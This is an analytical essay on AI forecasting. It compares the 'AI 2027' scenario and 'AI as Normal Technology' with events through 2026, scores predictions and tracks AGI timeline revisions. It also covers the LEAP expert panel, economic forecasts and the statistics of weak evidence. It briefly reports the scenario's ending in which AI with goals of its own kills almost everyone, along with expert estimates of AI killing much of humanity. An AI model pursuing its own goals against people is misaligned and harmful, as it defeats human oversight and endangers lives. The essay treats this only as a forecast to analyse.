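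## AI 2027 and 'AI as Normal Technology' compared with events

METR's graph can't show what happens once AI does most of a company's programming. In April 2025, two groups published opposite answers within two weeks of each other. "AI 2027" described AI automating AI research and becoming superintelligent within about a year, while "AI as Normal Technology" predicted decades of gradual change. People from both groups later looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

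### The two accounts

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Eli Lifland, a co-author, summarised the plot on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). Until the end of 2026, AI mostly gets better at coding. By early 2026, AI software is improving 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI's help. AI comes close to fully automating coding in early 2027, then takes over the research that produces its successors. About a year later, the company has superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. In one ending, AI with goals of its own kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

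*AI 2027* depicts AGI arriving in 2027, which its authors thought was the most likely single year, though they didn't think AGI by then was more likely than not. When it was published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and the medians of Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another author, were 2031. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile.

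*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Narayanan's related slides divide this process into stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, a few people adopt them, and everyone else adapts. They emphasise a big gap between models and products, because tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines automated most physical ones. But they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

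### What both sides expected

In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Narayanan and Kapoor. The article uses "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. The table lists what they all expected and what they disputed.

| Subject | Shared expectation | Disagreement |
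|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | How much high scores reveal about real work |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | The scenario's authors expect a fix within about ten years, Narayanan and Kapoor much later |
| Automating part of AI research | Faster progress, but not dramatically faster, because other parts hold it back | Whether automating all of it would lead to superintelligence |
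| Strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 on one side, and no expectation of it any time soon on the other |

Some of this agreement is loose enough to cover very different forecasts. Someone who gives AI a 30% chance of beating experts on every benchmark by 2028 and someone who gives it 90% can both sign a statement that it is possible. The failed search for disagreements is stronger evidence that near-term views are similar. It began at a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants tried to find strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised when they couldn't.

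Both sides also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, AI proved this forecast wrong in 2026 by solving a prominent open problem by itself. Since both sides made the forecast, the error is not evidence for one side over the other.

Newman went further in an essay for Second Thoughts, writing that the two views' predictions do not diverge until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that this would mean no evidence could distinguish the views before then, and Newman changed the wording to "do not diverge much". Lifland expects plenty of evidence, but worries that people won't change their minds because no single piece will be obvious.

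### Scoring the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated how fast each quantity in the scenario had really moved. If the scenario allowed six months for a gain that took a year, the pace is 50%. They averaged the results and used the average to stretch the rest of the story. An event that the scenario places at date *D* then has the expected date

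2025.25 + (D − 2025.25) / pace

where 2025.25 is the beginning of April 2025. The table applies this to two events, taking the start of 2027 for the Automated Coder and the start of 2028 for superintelligence.

| Pace | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

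In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. AI 2027 also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

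The average depends on how it is calculated. The AI Futures Project averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Giving every prediction equal weight would have raised the mean to 75% and the median to 84%. For METR's time horizon, the project originally published a graph with an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph and 104% of the pace on a corrected one, so the choice of graph determines whether the scenario looks much too fast or almost exactly right.

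AI's effect on AI research scored only 17%, which Newman first took to mean that AI was providing 17% of the predicted speedup. Kokotajlo explained that he and Lifland had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The effect had since grown at roughly the predicted rate, but from a lower starting point.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the increase came from new data, such as revenue, which had moved further ahead of the scenario. But the project had also dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts on which it had done badly, so the February and August figures aren't fully comparable.

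The scenario's clearest misses in 2026 were about politics and public opinion. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, as far as the authors could tell. Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the predicted level of security. The biggest error was about how much the public cared about AI, which had not risen at all on the survey the authors had chosen. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* had a similar record. Nardo (2026) writes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the essay's technical forecasts held up but most of its political and cultural ones didn't.

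#### What the score implies about gradual diffusion

The score of 75% measures how closely the AI 2027 scenario matched events. Whether those events favour the scenario over Narayanan and Kapoor's view also depends on how likely they were under that view, which is hard to judge because Narayanan and Kapoor made few forecasts with dates. If they would have given this much progress in coding and revenue a 50% chance, the progress favours the scenario by at most 2:1, or one bit.

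The score also assumes that the real world is following the scenario's path, only more slowly. By the formula above, a pace of 8% would put superintelligence in 2060. Narayanan and Kapoor think the steps after coding depend on real-world experience, which research inside an AI company can't replace, so they don't see AI as moving along this path at 8% of the speed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two accounts. A reader of Newman's essay similarly described *AI 2027* as two stories, fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and a huge leap afterwards, and argued that the first doesn't imply the second.

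Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. In a survey on AI progress in 2025, the median respondent overestimated progress on SWE-bench, predicting a score of 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. Respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview". But when a wide range of forecasters make the same errors, those errors provide little evidence for choosing between worldviews.

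Some rival forecasts were less accurate than AI 2027. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow technical progress. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who had agreed that benchmark scores would soar.

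Narayanan did name one test with a date. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Assistants such as Meta's Muse became popular in 2026, but popularity doesn't show that an assistant can handle unfamiliar errands reliably. Both sides thought that assistants might still fail at simple errands in 2029.

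### How Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 in November 2020, and 2027 at the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and 2038 in January 2024. Their medians have changed much less since *AI 2027* came out.

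| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers misreported these changes. They compared the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with the date that the project's later forecasting model gave for Lifland's median inputs, and implied that this date was Kokotajlo's view.

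Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later in 2025 only partly because of what AI did that year. Lifland moved his to 2033 after corrections to the forecasting model and a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. He then moved it to 2035 because of early results from a new forecasting model. When the project released that model in December 2025, its authors attributed their longer timelines more to the modelling changes than to new evidence. Kokotajlo also cited AI progress that had been somewhat slower than in the scenario.

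Data mattered more to the forecast changes of early 2026. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project cited METR's new task suite and the high scores of newly tested models. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5.

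Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. He was responding to new evidence, but none of METR's measurements showed what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

Lifland and Kokotajlo worked on the same model and discussed the same results, yet the gap between their median forecasts for AGI grew from three years to four during 2025 and was still about four in April 2026. New evidence moved both forecasts in the same direction but did little to settle their disagreement.

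The AI 2027 forecasts barely changed in August 2026, with dates moving slightly earlier. The forecasters also clarified that their dates assume development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts were ambiguous on this point, so small differences between old and new dates are hard to interpret.

### Forecasting from coding uplift and revenue

The August update gave less weight to time horizons, partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. The authors now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 2 means that they work twice as fast, and an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The simplest version of the method assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. The time until the Automated Coder is then

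T × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

where *T* is the doubling time, *u* is today's uplift and *U* is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo's median estimates are five months, 2 and 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table changes one of these estimates at a time.

| Change | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
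|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 40 | 5.3 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | February 2030 |

Doubling the required uplift delays the date by only five months, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. Its weakness is that current uplift is poorly measured. The 4 in the table comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The 1.04 comes from the low end of a METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. At Kokotajlo's pace, uplift would take 31 months to grow from 1.04 to 4, so people can disagree by that much about where the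 curve is today. The AI Futures Project told a reader that they "really wish" they had better estimates.

The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the gain doubled about every two months. But the first figure was the median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code, while the second was a geometric mean from a different survey. The authors lengthened the estimate to 3.5 months because the second survey was about an unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further after hearing other researchers' views.

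Even the most pessimistic inputs in the table give a date of 2030. To get 2050 from Kokotajlo's other estimates, the doubling time would have to exceed five years. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 would therefore reject the extrapolation itself, with good reason. If AI did 95% of programming work instantly and left 5% to people, programmers would be 20 times as productive. That meets the simple model's threshold, but a company that fired its programmers would have nobody to do the last 5%. One reader raised a version of this objection, asking how any speedup could show that AI works without people.

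The project's full model assumes that AI will eventually learn to do every coding task, because its authors find it unrealistic that people would always remain better at some important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last few failures to be much harder to remove. The model therefore assumes an answer to one of the main points in dispute, so its forecasts can't test that point.

Revenue is easier to measure and closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor care about, because customers have to find AI useful enough to pay for it. The AI Futures Project fits revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and revenue has so far grown tenfold with each 15-point rise in the index. The project then guesses how much the leading AI company will earn when the Automated Coder arrives. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold each year for several years, but the project expected this growth to slow and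 used a current rate of five to seven times a year.

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would reach $1.8 trillion in two years if its revenue grew sixfold each year, but $200 billion if it doubled each year. Revenue could therefore distinguish very fast growth from the growth of earlier technologies sooner than a benchmark could. But Newman pointed out that the figures for spring 2026 could support either side. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $60 billion was extraordinary for such a young technology but very low for AI as capable as the benchmarks implied. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power companies reserve for customers.

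The three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same person guessed the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

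In November 2026, the authors made a much larger change because of evidence from inside an AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, although METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

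Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, three months after they had described it as behind. The figure isn't comparable with coding uplift, because overall progress includes growth in computing power as well as better software. A programmer who works 1.7 times as fast speeds up overall progress by much less.

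In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. By November, all the update's authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything by the end of that year, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

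New data caused most of this change, but the size of the change depended on the model. One method kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and their median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November had been less than 4%. The forecasters were still trying to work out why the model had been wrong while using a filtered version of it for the new forecast.

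The measurement is also uncertain. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was.

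The short-timeline view had not predicted a speedup this large either. If someone expecting gradual diffusion would have given it a 1% chance, the finding favours Kokotajlo's forecast by less than 4:1, or two bits, even if METR's estimate is exactly right. That is still more evidence than most of the benchmark results in the earlier cases could provide. The finding also counts against the joint article's expectation, accepted by both sides a year earlier, that partial automation would not speed up research dramatically.

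Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the finding as a sign that AI might be less than a year from full recursive self-improvement (RSI). Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely confirmed METR's analysis but rejected that conclusion. METR's study provides evidence only about how quickly AI is automating AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is superhuman at everything else, because it may need data from fields where experiments are slow and success is hard to judge.

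Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, but they accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does start to improve itself. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, their view will therefore lose some support immediately. How much more it loses will depend on whether progress in medicine, law and ordinary office work also speeds up.

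## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" present the views of a handful of people with published positions to defend. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has put similar questions to several hundred people in regular surveys called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In spring 2026, the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public made almost the same forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of the year. But their dates for a milestone only slightly higher on the same scale ranged from 2028 to 2037.

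### Who sits on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult. Twenty of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Narayanan is a co-author of the report.

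The institute sends out a survey of five or six questions about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. Experts earn $2,000 for answering a full year of surveys, and there are prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, or about eight minutes a question, and superforecasters took twice as long.

People with certain views may be more willing to join such a panel. Among the experts who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct the results if AI company employees who answer surveys have different views from colleagues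 who don't.

Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar median forecasts, but individuals within each profession disagreed much more. On questions that asked for a range, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

### Agreement until December

The panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, and when AI would reach eight hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The table gives the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute and the doubling times they imply, assuming that AI reaches eight hours in the middle of the forecast year.

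| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Implied doubling time for the rest of 2026 | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Year in which AI reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Implied doubling time after 2026 | 2.8 years | 1.3 years | 7.4 years |

Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, roughly the growth that experts expected in the eight months after the survey opened. Yet they expected it to take three and a half years. Uncertainty doesn't explain this, because an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030 implies a median horizon of eight hours for that year. Experts must either have expected progress to slow to about a fifth of its pace as soon as 2026 ended or have answered the two questions without comparing them.

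The second explanation is plausible for many of them, given eight minutes a question. The institute supplies historical data with its questions, so everyone can extend the same trend for a few months. A forecast of a date several years away depends more on a person's general attitude to AI. The survey's design may therefore explain some of the agreement about 2026, and hasty answers may explain some of the disagreement about eight hours. Superforecasters, who had spent longest on the early surveys, gave the most consistent pair of forecasts.

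On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. That was already above the public's median for the end of December and 9% below the experts'. It is the last value on METR's original plot, and the November plot uses tasks that are too different to test these forecasts reliably. AI companies have released stronger models since May, and all three medians were probably too low.

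Even if the forecasts were far off, the result would do little to separate the groups. Suppose each group's forecast followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and the true figure for the end of 2026 was six hours. That result would favour the superforecasters over the experts by only 0.2 bits. It would favour the experts over the public by 0.9 bits, although their median dates for reaching eight hours were seven years apart.

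### Two decades from eight hours to AGI

Respondents to the same survey also forecast when a majority of panellists would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The median expert gave it a 25% chance of happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. This range reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty, not disagreement among experts.

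The 2050 median also leaves out the 20% chance that no such agreement comes this century. With that included, the date by which the expert gives AGI a 50% chance moves to about 2057. Neither group has a short timeline, so the panel's medians can't show whether people who expect AGI within ten years would have made different forecasts for 2026.

Experts forecast AGI 20 years after AI can complete eight-hour tasks, and superforecasters forecast it 19 years after. If AI reached that milestone in 2027 and experts kept the same interval, their median date for AGI would move from 2050 to 2047. Most of the expected wait comes after the milestone, and the horizon question does not measure how long that part will take.

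In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than AI experts did and underestimated progress on several benchmarks by a wider margin. On this panel, superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. The comparison is rough because the participants and definitions differed, but within the panel, superforecasters also revised their forecasts more than experts did.

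### How far panellists moved in nine months

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panellists to forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panellists gave a probability for each level, and the institute used these to calculate an expected level.

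| Expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 who answered both times. The gap between the two groups fell by about half, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Unlike Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose dates stayed about as far apart as before, these groups converged as AI advanced. But their forecasts were much closer to begin with, and they predicted AI's impact by 2040, not the date of AGI.

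The forecasts changed little between the two surveys, even though coding agents spread quickly and Mythos appeared in those nine months. Experts' average probability that AI would reach at least Level 9 rose from 32% to 35%, an increase in the odds by a factor of 1.14, or 0.19 bits.

The institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, but one level is a large difference. It separates electricity from agriculture, and someone who moved from 7.5 to 8.4 would count among the 74%. Of the rest, 15% raised their forecast by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level. It would be surprising if the events of those months had given so many people a reason to expect far less from AI. Some of them probably just gave a different answer the second time, as people do with difficult questions. If so, some of the large upward moves are noise too.

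### Do people with early dates expect a different next year?

Two groups can have the same median forecast for 2026 even if the individuals in each disagree widely, and those who expect AGI earliest might consistently predict the most progress for the coming year. Testing this requires matching each person's near-term forecasts with their own AGI date. Murphy and colleagues planned a similar analysis, comparing panellists' short-run accuracy with their long-run forecasts once enough questions had resolved.

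Epoch AI surveyed a different group of forecasters about AI progress in 2025 and compared those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests that people can expect benchmark scores to rise just as quickly and still have long timelines, because they think benchmarks measure progress poorly. The two groups' forecasts may have differed despite their equal accuracy, since one group could have been too high where the other was too low. Either way, the 2025 results gave little reason to prefer one group's AGI dates.

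The outcome of one early LEAP question separates its experts quite well. In 2025, a quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Another quarter gave it less than 30%. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved in November 2026, 14 years before the deadline. The proof favours the higher forecasts over the lower ones by at least 2.7:1, or 1.4 bits. As with the Olympiad gold, the experts who made the higher forecasts may just have known more about AI in mathematics, which would be little reason to trust their AGI dates.

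### The scenario question and its correction

The first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened. The institute originally reported the average expert's answers, 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, as the chances of those scenarios occurring.

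The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how far apart a probability and a share of votes can be. Adapting titotal's numbers, suppose a forecaster thinks that 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid, and that 20% would choose it even if it wasn't. If *p* is the forecaster's probability of rapid progress, the expected share of votes for "rapid" is

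0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)

A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should answer 36%, and one who answers 23% thinks the chance is only about 4%. The answer is sure to match the forecaster's probability only if the forecaster expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

Nobody knows how many respondents worked this out. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspected that many others had too, since the scenario descriptions filled more than three pages. The published 23% is therefore probably a mixture of probabilities and expected votes.

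After an exchange with titotal, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question's design by saying that it can score a forecast of a vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. Karger, one of the report's authors, added that other evidence supported each of its five main findings. titotal accepted that this was only one of 18 questions, but thought it was the one many readers cared about most. titotal proposed asking for the probability directly, alongside a question that could be scored.

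Yarrow Bouchard, who had first noticed the problem, also objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, while forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Bouchard thought the chance of AI having all the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 was below one in a thousand. People who expect less progress than the slow scenario describes can still choose it as the closest match, but calling so much progress "slow" may lead them to raise their other forecasts.

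Progress since then has made the scenarios harder to apply. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Coding agents in 2026 could do much longer tasks than that, but household robots had no comparable success. If this continues, panellists in 2030 will have to decide whether software or household robots matter more, and their votes will partly reflect that choice.

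The AGI question also depends on a vote of the panellists, so its dates are forecasts of when most of them will agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after AGI arrives. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most panellists will take five years to recognise it should answer 2045.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) separately criticizes the institute's summary of its fifth survey as less nuanced than the full report. The survey was about when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because the institute recruited its superforecasters from a list that Good Judgment maintains.

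### Disagreement about what capable AI would do

A related working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, and asked them directly for the probability of each scenario. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Yet the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by only about 2.5% a year, compared with official and private long-run forecasts of around 1.7%.

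The researchers also asked what would happen to the economy in each scenario. In the rapid-progress scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 62% to 55%. Experts attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. These are large changes, but the United States grew at a similar rate after the Second World War.

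Asking for both sets of numbers lets the researchers separate two sources of disagreement. A person's overall forecast is the average of their forecasts for each scenario, weighted by its probability:

expected growth = Σ P(scenario) × growth in that scenario

The table shows three invented forecasters, with the slow and moderate scenarios combined.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
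|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 3% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Ben | 50% | 3% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Carla | 20% | 8% | 2% | 3.2% |

Anna and Ben disagree about AI, while Anna and Carla disagree about economics. All three will agree if progress isn't rapid. If it is, Anna and Ben will still agree, but the gap between Anna and Carla will grow from one percentage point to five.

Karger and colleagues found that real experts were more like Anna and Carla. They disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Their forecasts also varied more in the rapid scenario. A few years of rapid AI progress could therefore leave experts disagreeing more about the economy than they do now.

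This matters more for timelines that use an economic milestone, such as Barnett's growth above 30% or Newman's AI that can replace people in 95% of economic activity, than for those that define AGI by ability alone. Two economists could both expect AI to match top experts in 2035 and still disagree about growth in 2050.

The scenarios also stop at 2030, but the long-run economic forecasts run to 2050. Two people who agree about AI in 2030 may disagree about whether progress will then stall or speed up, and the one who expects it to speed up will forecast more growth by 2050. Comparing their forecasts within a 2030 scenario would count this as a disagreement about economic effects, although it is about the pace of AI progress after 2030. Some of the disagreement that the study attributes to economics may therefore be about timelines.

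The institute used similar scenarios in LEAP's next two surveys, whose published summaries give no new AGI dates. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2% if progress by 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The odds are 5.4 times as high in the rapid scenario, a difference of 2.4 bits. That is far more than most of the near-term questions in the 2023 study would have moved either side. But the rapid scenario involves AI that surpasses people at most tasks, which is close to AGI itself, so the dispute about AGI's date would be nearly over by the time anyone could observe it.

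The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median forecast in July's survey on benefits was 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%, so even Carla's 8% is within the range a typical expert considers possible.

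## Adding up many weak observations

Few of the near-term results that forecasters have argued over provided more than two bits of evidence about when AGI will arrive, and most provided less than one. But dozens of such results come in every year, and weak evidence can add up. Twenty independent results that each favour a short timeline by 1.2:1, or 0.26 bits, together provide 5.3 bits. That is a ratio of 1.2²⁰, or about 38:1, enough to take someone from even odds to 97% confidence in a short timeline.

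Real results rarely add up this well, because some of them favour the other side and most of them are related.

### How many results it takes

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s for quality control in factories, shows how long weak evidence takes to accumulate. It multiplies the likelihood ratios as results come in and stops when the product reaches a limit in either direction. Suppose someone starts at even odds and stops at 20:1 for either view. They would settle on the wrong view about one time in 21. If every result favoured short timelines by 1.2:1, they would need 17 results to stop.

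With some results going the other way, it takes longer. The average number needed follows from Wald's lemma, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Average sample number*, uses for this purpose:

average number of results = average total evidence at the stop / average evidence per result

When counting stops, the evidence totals about 4.3 bits. It points in the right direction 20 times out of 21, so the average is 3.9 bits in the right direction after subtracting the wrong cases. The average evidence per result also has to include the times the expected result doesn't happen. The table shows three kinds of result, each of which favours the short view by 1.2:1 when it happens.

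| Chance of the result, short view | Chance of the result, long view | If it doesn't happen | Average number needed if the short view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 2.5:1 for the long view | 37 |
| 60% | 50% | 1.25:1 for the long view | 135 |
| 12% | 10% | 1.02:1 for the long view | 1,300 |

When each benchmark score has an 80% chance of being reached on the short view and a 70% chance on the long one, the total takes about 105 results on average to reach the limit if the short view is right. The number is similar if the long view is right. These averages are slightly too low, because the last result usually carries the total a little past the limit.

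A different analysis of the same results can't improve on these figures, because Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer results on average.

### What dependence does

Suppose that *n* measurements have normally distributed errors of the same size, and that every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. An error here is the amount by which a result differs from what a view predicted. If the short view predicts higher values than the long view by the same amount on every measurement, then the *n* measurements are worth only

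n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of their average, which is larger than it would be with independent errors by the factor in brackets. If each measurement alone would give a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio is 1.2 raised to this effective number.

| Correlation | Effective number of 20 measurements | Combined ratio | Combined ratio with unlimited measurements |
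|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 38 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
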